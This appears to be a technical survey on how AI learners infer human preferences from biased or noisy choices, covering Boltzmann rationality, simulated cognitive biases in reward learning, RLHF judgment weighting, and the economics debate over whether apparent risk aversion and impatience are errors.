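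The biases in Skalse and Abate's proofs don't require unusual precision. Leaning half a percentage point towards the option on the left takes no thought. Discounting at 0.95 is no harder than discounting at 0.90. Limited minds are probably more prone to mistakes about the environment than unlimited ones, because leaving out details saves effort. The large rewards that nearly cancel are an assumption about what people want, so a theory of how people think cannot exclude them.

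Requiring the person's behaviour to be tractable therefore cannot restore the guarantees alone. A stronger theory of limited computation might do more, but neither Skalse and Abate nor Hong and colleagues prove anything about people with limited computation. Skalse and Abate's suggestions for further work include more realistic discounting and risk aversion, but not limited computation. Their framework would also need a measure of mental effort. It describes an environment by listing its states, and computers can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of that list. For errands with 20 stops, the list has about 10 million entries, one for each combination of where the person is and which stops she has already made. A theorem about people with limited computation would have to measure the work relative to the number of stops instead of the length of the list.

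Resource rationality does limit how much a person's mistakes lose her compared with the best choice. Suppose she could find the best choice with a strategy that takes effort worth k to her. Her actual strategy then loses her at most k on average, or she would do better to switch. A learner given k could reject any reward function under which her usual behaviour loses her more than that. It would still have to allow for any mistake that loses her less than k, including choosing the worse of two options whose values differ by 0.01.

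## Experiments on treating human mistakes as random noise

Worst-case theorems show how badly a wrong rationality model can mislead a learner, but not how often it does. Most designers assume Boltzmann rationality anyway and treat every mistake as noise. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), this is still the usual model of human feedback, and it captures the important fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. But it is an odd account of limited thinking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* objects that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action before choosing at random. Human mistakes are also systematic, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research.

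Treating human mistakes as random noise can be useful even if it describes people poorly. If a learner can lower β until the noise accounts for everything it doesn't model about a person's thinking, it may not need a model of that thinking. Researchers have tested this idea since 2019, mostly on simulated people, because a real person's reward function isn't known and so can't be used to check the learner's answer.

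### Building biases into simulated people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner solves:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) ]

V(s) is how good it is to be in situation s. For each action a, the planner considers every situation s′ that might follow. She adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of being in s′, weights the result by its probability P, and sums over the possibilities. V(s) is the total for the best action. Each bias changes one part of the equation:

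| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains, and large amounts shrink |
| Extremal bias | The best single moment counts, instead of the sum of all moments |
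| Myopia | γ is too low, or planning stops after a few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones |

To model the illusion of control, for example, they raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, an 80% chance becomes a 94% chance.

Chan and colleagues put these simulated people in 20 small random environments. They gave the learner 64 candidate reward functions and the exact type and strength of each person's bias. After 30 steps of behaviour, the learner did better with biased people than with perfect planners for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

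Mistakes can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who never makes mistakes picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 1 or by 2. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, she picks A 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 2, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices can reveal everything about what a person wants in situations where perfect choices reveal nothing.

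Limited planning can have the same effect. In one of the grids, a large reward lies beyond a dangerous hole and a small one lies closer. A perfect planner always makes the detour to the large reward, so her route doesn't show whether the small one is worth anything to her. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it has any value to her, so her route does show this.

The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator, where the learner had four candidate reward functions. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two cars regardless of what they wanted, and the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When they planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake, and the probability rose to about 50%.

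This is encouraging because a limit on a person's thinking can make their preferences easier to infer. But the learner in these tests knew the limit exactly.

### When the learner mistakes a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever bias the person really had. The learner often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

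A learner does less harm when it is unsure what a person wants than when it is confident and wrong. Suppose it starts by giving each of four reward functions a probability of 25%. If it misreads a short-sighted person's choices, it may end up 95% sure of the wrong one. In the grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes she considered both concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

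An approximate model of the bias avoided much of this harm. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The learner also did better when it assumed that a person discounted the future too heavily but she actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, or the reverse. So a learner may benefit from knowing that people plan only a short way ahead, even if it doesn't know how far.

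These results count against treating mistakes as random noise, but β = 10 is a high value, which describes a person who rarely makes a mistake of any size. A learner with a lower β would have trusted the misleading behaviour less.

### Measuring β instead of guessing it

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this remedy. In an initial calibration phase, the researchers tell a person what to want, watch what she does, and choose the β that makes her behaviour most likely. The learner then uses that β to infer preferences that aren't known in advance.

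The simulations used 10-by-10 grids with squares in four colours, and the learner had to infer how much each colour was worth. Every candidate reward function had the same overall size, so a larger β could not be mistaken for stronger preferences. The researchers scored each inference by its regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward function leads to the best behaviour and 1 if the resulting behaviour is no better than random.

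For people who really were Boltzmann-rational but very unreliable, a fitted β did much better than the usual default of 1. Setting β too high was worse than setting it too low, so *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends guessing low when β is uncertain. In the first section's example, a single mistake led a learner with β = 5 to favor the wrong order by about 22,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1, and a few better choices would reverse them.

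One of the supporting proofs is faulty. It is meant to show that, for any β, no reward function fits the choices of a person who never makes mistakes better than the true one. But if A is better than B by 1 and she always picks A, a reward function with a gap of 2 fits her choices better. The error comes from leaving out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The asymmetry in the experiments does not depend on this proof.

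The researchers then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret when people had either myopia or extremal bias. When people had both, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner was given the true biases. These figures are uncertain by about 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

The two paths from the first section show how a fitted β can help. A woman who looks only one step ahead usually takes path one (3 now) over path two (1 now and x later), whatever x is. Suppose the calibration includes equal numbers of choices with x = 0, where path one is better in the long run, and with x = 5, where path two is better. She behaves the same way in both cases, and the best-fitting β is 0. The learner then ignores her choices. It no longer infers that the later reward is worthless to her, but it can't learn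 what the reward is worth either.

Fitting β did not help when people were optimistic. The best value varied between reward functions, so a value measured in calibration did not carry over to new ones. When people were extremely optimistic, no combination of β and reward function described their behaviour well.

With severe myopia (γ = 0.1), Boltzmann rationality could fit the behaviour closely, but many different reward functions fitted it about equally well, so the close fit did not show which one was correct. A designer who checks only how well the model predicts behaviour would not notice this.

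### A test with people in a hurry

The researchers also tested seven people. Each was shown a reward function to follow and gave two kinds of feedback. In demonstrations, they steered through a grid with slippery controls at six steps a second. In comparisons, they said which of two finished routes was better, with no time limit.

Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), probably because people answered them almost perfectly. Seven people is a small sample, but the result makes sense. A person who has a sixth of a second for each move will make many slips in no particular direction, and β measures this kind of error.

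The largest benefit came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). With the default β, the learner assumed that people were as reliable at giving demonstrations as at making comparisons. Once it had measured how reliable they were at each, it could ask for more of the feedback that they were good at giving. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, because each one is a choice among many routes, while comparisons were more informative when people were unreliable, because they offer only two options.

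β is harder to calibrate outside an experiment because researchers can't assign people their goals in real life. Even a value of β that is calibrated well for one task may not apply to another that is easier or less rushed.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

A learner could instead try to work out how a person plans, without a list of biases from psychology. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network that can represent many ways of planning. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The researchers could train it to match a person's behaviour and then use it to infer her rewards from that behaviour.

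As Armstrong and Mindermann had shown, this is impossible without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and tried two methods. In the first, they used 7,000 maps on which the person's rewards were known to learn how she planned, then inferred her rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, they had no known rewards. They assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to plan perfectly and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

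The maps were 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people, half of them with Boltzmann noise, and measured how much of the maximum reward an assistant earned using the inferred reward function. On average, it earned 89.5% with the method that used known rewards and 86.4% with the method that didn't. When the researchers used the same kind of network but assumed Boltzmann rationality, the assistant earned 79.7%, and when they assumed perfect choice, it earned 67.0%.

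Learning the bias was therefore worth 7 to 10 percentage points. Unfortunately, the network was itself a clumsy planner. For people who really did choose optimally, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%. The table compares the method that had known rewards with two simpler ones:

| Simulated person | Learned planner | Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | Exact planner that assumes optimal choice |
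|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 86.9% | 73.9% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 81.0% | 77.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 70.7% | 97.5% |
| No bias, noisy | 91.4% | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 95.6% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 79.2% | 84.1% | 8.7% |
| Hyperbolic discounter, noisy | 98.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |

When people's choices had no random noise, the exact planner did better than the learned one even when it was wrong about the bias, but when their choices were noisy, the exact planner sometimes failed almost completely. In these mazes, ignoring randomness did much more harm than ignoring a bias.

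Real people are noisy, so the last four rows are the most relevant. The assumption of Boltzmann noise worked nearly as well as learning the planner for noisy people who were unbiased or short-sighted, and slightly better for those who were overconfident. It worked much worse for the hyperbolic discounter, who heads for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way. The scoring was also lenient. Shah and colleagues suggest that an assistant could do well in these mazes just by finding the best square and staying there, so mistakes about the other squares would barely lower its score.

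When they dropped the assumption that people are close to optimal, the network predicted people's moves better. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of a person who chose optimally, compared with 64% when it started from a perfect planner. But an assistant that used its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted just 26% of moves, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, but still recovered 98.1% of the reward. This supports Christiano's warning that a good predictive model does not separate what a person wants from her mistakes.

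### Misjudging which options a person considered

So far, the learner knew what the options were. But a person with limited attention may not notice some of her options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who sees only the expensive peanuts because the packet is flashy. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

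Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and each ten minutes of commuting is worth −1 to her. She finds two flats, with commutes of 50 and 60 minutes, and takes the closer one. The learner wrongly thinks she chose from flats with commutes of 20, 30 and 50 minutes. With β = 1, her choice favours the hypothesis that she enjoys commuting over the hypothesis that she dislikes it by 24 to 1. If the learner had known which flats she considered, the same choice would have favoured the hypothesis that she dislikes commuting by 2.7 to 1.

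Lowering β only makes the error grow more slowly. With β = 0.1, the odds for the false hypothesis fall to 1.4 to 1 after one choice. But after ten such choices they rise to about 28 to 1, because each one favors the false hypothesis.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in simulated grids where reaching the goal was worth 2 and some squares contained lava. They varied which routes the person considered and which the learner believed she had considered. The average loss was 0.23 when the learner's list included every route she had considered plus a better one she had missed. It was 2.06 when the list included the better route but left out some she had considered. Half the tests in each group produced no loss, but the largest loss was 24.7.

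Because the learner's list left out her other options, the flat she took was the worst on it, and the learner concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she did want. If the list had also included the flat at 60 minutes, the odds for the false hypothesis would have been about 7 to 1 instead of 24 to 1. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner should assume a longer list when it is unsure which options a person had.

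They also prove that such errors can cancel out. The average loss is zero if the person would choose the same thing from her actual options as from the learner's list of them, and the learner is as likely to list too few options as too many. Limited attention breaks both conditions. A learner that assumes people notice everything will always overestimate what they considered. And a person who misses the best option can't choose it, so her choice depends on which options she noticed.

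Their lists were mostly random, but real attention is not random. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That small misunderstanding led to a loss of 0.67.

### A different β for each judgment

Work in 2026 applies these ideas to the human judgments that developers use to train language models. Some questions reliably mislead people. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

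If three out of four judges give the wrong answer, a learner with any fixed β will infer that the wrong answer is better. The choice of β only affects the size of the inferred difference, which is 1.1 with β = 1 and 11 with β = 0.1.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore gave each judgment its own β. A second language model estimated the probability D that the answer a judge preferred was the product of a cognitive bias. On their larger dataset, they set

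β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.40 − D)))

A judgment with D = 0.2 gets a β of almost 1, and one with D = 0.5 gets a β of about 0.05. If the three wrong answers have a β of 0.05 and the right one has a β of 1, the learner infers that the right answer is better by about 2.4.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 different biases. They generated the judgments rather than collecting them from people, with three biased judgments for every correct one. Before training on these judgments, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 lowered its accuracy to 1.8%, and other fixed values did about as badly. Training with a separate β for each judgment instead raised its accuracy to 67.6%.

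When half of the generated judgments were right and half were wrong, the scores were 47.9% with a fixed β and 82.7% with a variable β. Even with five biased judgments for every correct one, the new method scored 53.5%.

Its success depended on how well the second model could spot each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where that model was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

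In an additional test especially relevant to theories of limited thinking, Horter and colleagues used a smaller set of 205 questions. Setting β according to how likely a question was to mislead people, regardless of which answer they gave, produced 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β. Setting it according to the chosen answer produced 54.6%. The learner needs information about which answer a person would give if she took a shortcut, because a question's difficulty alone provides no reason to trust the minority over the majority.

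The method now works more like a filter than a rationality model in the usual sense. A Boltzmann-rational person has a certain reliability before she chooses, but here β depends on what she chose, and the model applying the filter already has an estimate of which answers are wrong. This is reasonable for a question about probability, which has a right answer. But if someone prefers a short reply to a thorough one, the filter might discard a real preference because it looks like laziness. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

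### Which limits on thinking behave like noise

Mistakes made under time pressure can often be modeled as random noise. The people who steered through a grid at six moves a second tried to follow the best route but slipped off it, and a fitted β described their behavior well enough to improve the learner's conclusions. If a person picks the better of two options more than half the time, and the learner knows what the options were, enough choices will reveal the right order for any positive β.

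A limit on how far people look ahead, or on how many options they notice, can change which option they choose most often. A fitted β may then keep the learner from being confidently wrong, as it did for the woman on path one, but only by making the learner disregard her choices. To learn from her choices, the learner needs to know something about how she thinks, though Chan and colleagues' results suggest that rough knowledge can be enough.

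With more than two options, a reward function may misrepresent people's choices even when it is fitted to complete data on every pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four possible answers to one question, A, B, C and D. Judges prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time and C to B 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the Boltzmann formula can only approximate the judges' choices. When each comparison is weighted by how often the language model gives the answers being compared, the average log odds favour A and B over C and D, but the best-fitting reward function gives C and D the higher average reward.

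## Apparent preferences that come from the difficulty of a choice

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what people were supposed to want, so they could recognise a mistake. Economists who study real choices about money usually know only what people chose. They often explain the regular patterns they find in these choices as tastes, such as a dislike of risk or of waiting. But people may also choose this way because they find it hard to work out what an option is worth to them.

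### A lottery and its riskless mirror

A 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average, and a 90% chance pays $22.50. People typically value the first at more than its average and the second at less. With losses, their attitude to risk reverses, and they would pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90% chance. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky explained it with prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory also includes loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses.

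*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) tested whether these patterns require risk. Participants read descriptions of 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out its contents, which gives a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would add up the contents of all the boxes, divide by 100 and pay out the result. The boxes hold $2,250 in total, so the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Anyone who wants money should value it at exactly that, whatever their attitude to risk.

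Oprea measured what the boxes were worth to each person with a list of choices between the boxes and a plain sum of money that rose by $1 in each row. Someone who chooses the boxes when the sum is $18 but the money when it is $19 values the boxes at about $18.50. In the main experiment, 184 people valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors. Each person had a 20% chance of receiving the result of one of their choices.

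The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. To test loss aversion, Oprea put a loss, such as $10, in half the boxes and looked for the smallest gain in the other half that would persuade people to accept. In lotteries, people wanted gains one and a half to two times as large as the loss. But if the gain is $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so a person who refuses it gives up $2.

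People who made larger errors of this kind in mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payout (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much apparent taste for risk is a systematic mistake people make because they find lotteries hard to evaluate, though he accepts that real tastes for risk may also exist.

Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. When Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, and in some tasks $20 instead of $25, the results hardly changed. He suggests that people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. The tractable cognition thesis gives no reason to expect these errors, since averaging the contents of the boxes is an easy problem by its standard. Resource rationality could explain them if people find careful evaluation tiring and the stakes are low.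 In line with this, the fourfold pattern was weaker, though still clear, among university students playing for five times as much money.

A single habit could produce the whole fourfold pattern. Suppose a person is unsure of her answer and moves it 30% of the way towards the middle of the list, which is $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses:

| Contents of the 100 boxes | What the mirror pays | Her valuation | Her apparent attitude to risk |
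|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hold $25 | $22.50 | $19.50 | Cautious |
| 10 hold $25 | $2.50 | $5.50 | Adventurous |
| 90 hold a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$19.50 | Adventurous |
| 10 hold a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$5.50 | Cautious |

### Did people understand the mirrors?

In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu re-analysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at what the mirrors paid, but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

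Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He thinks some people mistook the mirrors for lotteries and others answered carelessly. Careless answers would fall anywhere on the list, so on average they would be too high for the 10-box mirror and too low for the 90-box one.

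Carelessness could even produce the exact averages in the table. If 70% of people valued each mirror correctly and 30% chose a row at random, the average valuation of the 90-box mirror would again be $19.50. But the median would be $22.50, while it would be $19.50 if everyone moved their answer towards the middle.

Much of the dispute is about this difference. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that his critics changed the statistic as well as the sample. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of every mirror in the fourfold and loss-aversion tasks erred in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three-quarters of the wrong valuations. But the direction of these errors is weak evidence against carelessness, because someone who chose a row at random for the 90-box mirror would undervalue it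 about 90% of the time. The results suggest that most people in this group valued mirrors correctly and a minority did not.

Oprea also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants. They had to correct each mistake before going on, and their error rate on the questions about mirrors more than halved between the first and the last. He attributes the mistakes to low effort, since people who made more of them also gave valuations further from the average payout in lotteries. Careless answering could explain that pattern in lotteries, which mistaking a mirror for a lottery could not.

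New experiments have strengthened the critics' case. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked 1,200 people to choose between a certain sum and a bag of tickets. For example, half the tickets might be worth $30 and the rest nothing, with a certain sum of $14 or $16. People who chose the bag would receive the value of one random ticket in the risky version, and the average value of all the tickets in the riskless version. The certain sum was slightly higher than the tickets' average value in half the tasks and lower by the same amount in the other half, so someone who always chose the higher average would take the certain sum 50% of the time.

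In the risky version, people chose the certain sum 78% of the time. In the riskless version they chose it 60% of the time, and only 53% when an on-screen message reminded them that the task involved no risk. People who saw the reminder still took the smaller amount in 27% of riskless tasks, but these errors no longer favored the certain sum by much. People who had answered every comprehension question correctly were slightly more cautious about real lotteries, choosing the certain sum 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. If low effort explained the caution, they should have been less cautious than the others.

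Bernheim and colleagues measured caution in choices between two options and did not test the full fourfold pattern. They also don't claim to have shown that caution about small gambles is a sound preference. But their results make it doubtful that mirrors can show it to be a mistake. People clearly misjudge riskless sums described in a complicated way, but it is much less certain that this explains most of their caution about lotteries.

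### Impatience without any delay

A similar question arises about hyperbolic discounting, in which people seem very impatient about short delays but much more patient, per month of delay, about long ones.

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) created mirrors of these choices by removing the delay. People valued sums they would receive immediately, but had to work out each sum by repeatedly discounting a starting amount. Suppose $100 shrinks by 4% at each step. After one step $96 is left, and after twelve steps about $61. Someone who guesses $90 and $70 is treating the single step as a cut of 10% and the twelve steps as cuts of about 3% each. Her guesses look like hyperbolic discounting, although she doesn't have to wait for the money.

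The researchers found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern with and without delays. The pattern was stronger among people who made inconsistent choices, and it grew when the researchers made the payments harder to evaluate. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Complexity and time* (2023), ignoring these effects "severely inflates" estimates of present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards.

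Some participants may have misunderstood these mirrors too. But *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) points out that the argument doesn't depend only on mirrors. The effect of making the payments harder to evaluate is especially useful evidence, because harder arithmetic gives people no reason to mind waiting more. However, the conclusion is about money, and doesn't show that someone who can't resist a cigarette has miscalculated.

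### Asking people how sure they are

A learner could also ask people whether they found a choice difficult. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, given her own preferences. For example, someone might value a 70% chance of $20 at $13 but think the right figure could be anywhere between $11 and $15 (VoxEU, *Cognitive uncertainty*). In another version, people choose between two options and then state, as a percentage, how certain they are that they made their best decision.

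Enke and Graeber found that uncertain people responded too little to changes in probability, so their answers were closer to the middle, like those in the table. This happened in choices between gambles, judgments about probabilities and economic forecasts.

Treating every choice made with low confidence as a likely mistake can mislead a learner. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people were more confident when they took the certain sum than when they took the gamble. A learner that ignored low-confidence choices would mostly ignore the gambles people accepted, and conclude that they disliked risk even more than their choices suggest. A learner that relied on mirrors could instead conclude that their caution was the mistake.

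Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they were unsure. For half of the risky choices that people were unsure about, the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive. The main reason suggested a poor decision, such as a doubtful shortcut, for only 22% of these choices. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave the first reason. In 74% of those cases, people said that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which decision was best. So most of them seem to have understood the question, but people can find a choice hard and still choose well. Enke and Graeber themselves say that cognitive uncertainty is not a general test for mistakes, and that in some tasks the most confident people are often wrong.

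### What a learner would do with the same choices

Suppose a woman values the 90-box lottery at $18 and its mirror at $19.50. She owns the lottery, and someone offers her AI assistant $20 for it. The assistant could interpret her valuations in three ways:

| Interpretation | Error in her valuation of the lottery | Amount she would give up to avoid the risk | Value of the lottery to her | Accept $20? |
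|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices show what she wants | $0 | $4.50 | $18 | Yes |
| She undervalues both by $3 because they are hard to evaluate | $3 | $1.50 | $21 | No |
| She mistook the mirror for a lottery | Unknown, perhaps $0 | Up to $4.50 | Perhaps $18 | Probably |

A standard model treats the whole $4.50 as a dislike of risk, which implies selling the lottery. A model that allows for limits on thinking treats part of it as an error, which implies keeping the lottery. The second interpretation assumes that she makes the same error in both tasks. Oprea warns against this assumption because risk may itself make an option harder to evaluate. If so, the lottery could be worth more than $21 to her.

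The stakes can be higher with impatience. If the woman values $100 next month at $90 today, then under a standard model she is willing to lose 10% to avoid a month's wait. An assistant that acted on this would take out expensive loans for her. If she had misjudged how much a month's delay should matter, the assistant would repeat her error on a larger scale. Modeling her as Boltzmann-rational doesn't solve the problem, because her errors aren't random.

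Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be foolish, since a quick guess may be the best use of a person's own effort. She is right not to spend ten minutes avoiding a $3 error, but an assistant can do the sum with almost no effort from her, so it should not copy her guess.

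### Data that could tell an error from a value

Mirrors can help if the observer also checks that people understand them. Someone who knows that a mirror involves no risk and still undervalues it has made an error. If the same person makes the same kind of error in a range of mirrors, the observer has some reason to expect it in her lottery choices, although careless answering in both could also explain the correlation.

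Researchers can also test a preference by asking about it in different ways. When Oprea replaced the list of choices with another standard method of valuation, people's answers changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. A taste for risk should not depend so heavily on how the question is asked. Data Colada recommends simple choices, such as $2.50 for certain against a 10% chance of $25, because careless answers then move the result towards an even split and can't produce the fourfold pattern. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not mirrors.

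An observer can also repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. Using data on 948 choices between a lottery and a certain sum, Enke and Graeber found that more people contradicted themselves when the lottery's possible payouts were further apart, which suggests that such lotteries are harder to evaluate. But a person who is nearly indifferent between the two options will also contradict herself, and in that case neither answer is much of a mistake.

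Offering people help can help show whether a choice reflects a preference or the difficulty of choosing. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who simply wanted the money sooner would have less reason to follow it. But in earlier studies that Oprea cites, telling people a lottery's average payout had little effect on how they valued it. Oprea argues that their caution may still come from the difficulty of the choice, because they have to work out how much they mind the risk, and the average doesn't tell them that.

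### Preferences that people construct as they choose

All these tests assume that the woman already has a preference, which her choice may or may not express. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a likely small win over a bet with an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. Perhaps they had no settled ranking of the two bets, and choosing and pricing led them to construct different rankings.

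If that is right, the mirror experiments show less about preferences than they seem to. A mirror has a correct value for anyone who wants more money, so a wrong answer is an error whether or not the person had thought about it before. A lottery has no such value, so to say that the woman undervalued it by $3, the assistant has to assume that it was really worth $21 to her before anyone asked. Oprea defines a mistake as a choice that fails to match a person's true ranking of the options, which requires the same assumption.

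Cognitive uncertainty is also open to both interpretations. A person who gives a range of $11 to $15 may have a precise value within it that she can't find, or she may have no value more precise than the range. In the second case, an assistant that settles on $13 has invented a preference for her, though a harmless one if the assistant only turns down offers of $10 and accepts offers of $16. It would do better to record the range and consult her when an offer falls inside it.

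People who construct their preferences can still make errors. Someone who pays more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance of $25 has made an error on any view, provided she wants money. People can also give worse answers because they misread the question or forget something they care about. But if people construct their preferences, an observer can't call an answer wrong just because the person would have answered a different question differently.

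### What a person would choose after more thought

A common reply is that a person's preferences are what she would choose if she thought for longer. On this view, the woman's valuation of $18 is an error if she would have said $21 on reflection. Some evidence supports treating such patterns as errors. Oprea cites studies in which several anomalies in risky choice weaken or disappear as people gain experience, and two in which people endorse the usual principles of rational choice but break them when choosing between lotteries.

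But the reply assumes that further thought would lead to one answer. If the woman would reach $21 by considering her savings first and $18 by considering her regrets first, "what she would choose after more thought" doesn't identify a single preference. The reply also assumes that thinking reveals what she wants without changing it. She might become more cautious after reading about people who lost their savings, and an observer would have to decide whether she had discovered a preference or acquired one.

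If a person's preferences are what she would choose after enough thought, someone has to say how much thought is enough. An afternoon is plenty for a choice between two lotteries, but she could never think long enough to consider every possible basket from forty goods. For the basket, "what she would choose" then means what a perfect optimiser with her utility function would choose. This assumes the utility function that her reflection was supposed to supply, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that she has one.

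Bernheim and colleagues separate errors in understanding the options or optimising over them from errors about what to aim for. Evidence can show that a person misunderstood her options. But they can't see what evidence would prove that someone who understood every consequence and optimised correctly should have had a different aim. More thought can therefore correct the woman's arithmetic and her grasp of the rules, but if she is still cautious then, an assistant has no grounds for calling her caution a mistake.

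An observer can partly test whether more thought would lead a person to one answer. Suppose the woman values a lottery at $18 when she uses a list and at $21 when she makes a series of single choices. The observer could show her the difference, explain the payouts, and give her a week to think. If both answers move to $20, whichever method she used first, the observer has good reason to treat $20 as what the lottery is worth to her. If the answers still differ, more thought has not produced a single preference for the assistant to act on.

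## Methods that infer preferences by modelling limited planning

An observer who can't ask a person to think again has to work from what she did. He can write a computer program that plans the way he believes she does, limits included, and look for the wants and limits that make the program behave like her. Researchers call this inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(wants, limits | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants, limits) × P(wants, limits)

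The program supplies the first term on the right, and the second term is the observer's prior belief. Inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality uses the same rule but represents the person's limits only through β.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person who can hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. A "naive" discounter doesn't foresee that a treat will tempt her more when it is close, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid it. The program jointly infers the person's values, her beliefs, whether she is naive or sophisticated, k, and how noisy her choices are.

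For example, Alice can reach a donut shop in two minutes. In another direction, a vegetarian café is five minutes away, and the road to it passes an identical donut shop after three minutes. A donut is worth 6 to her, a meal at the café is worth 15, and k is 1. At the start, after discounting for delay, the nearer donut is worth 6/3 = 2 and the café meal is worth 15/6 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second donut shop, a donut is worth 6 and the café meal is worth only 15/3 = 5, so she goes in for a donut.

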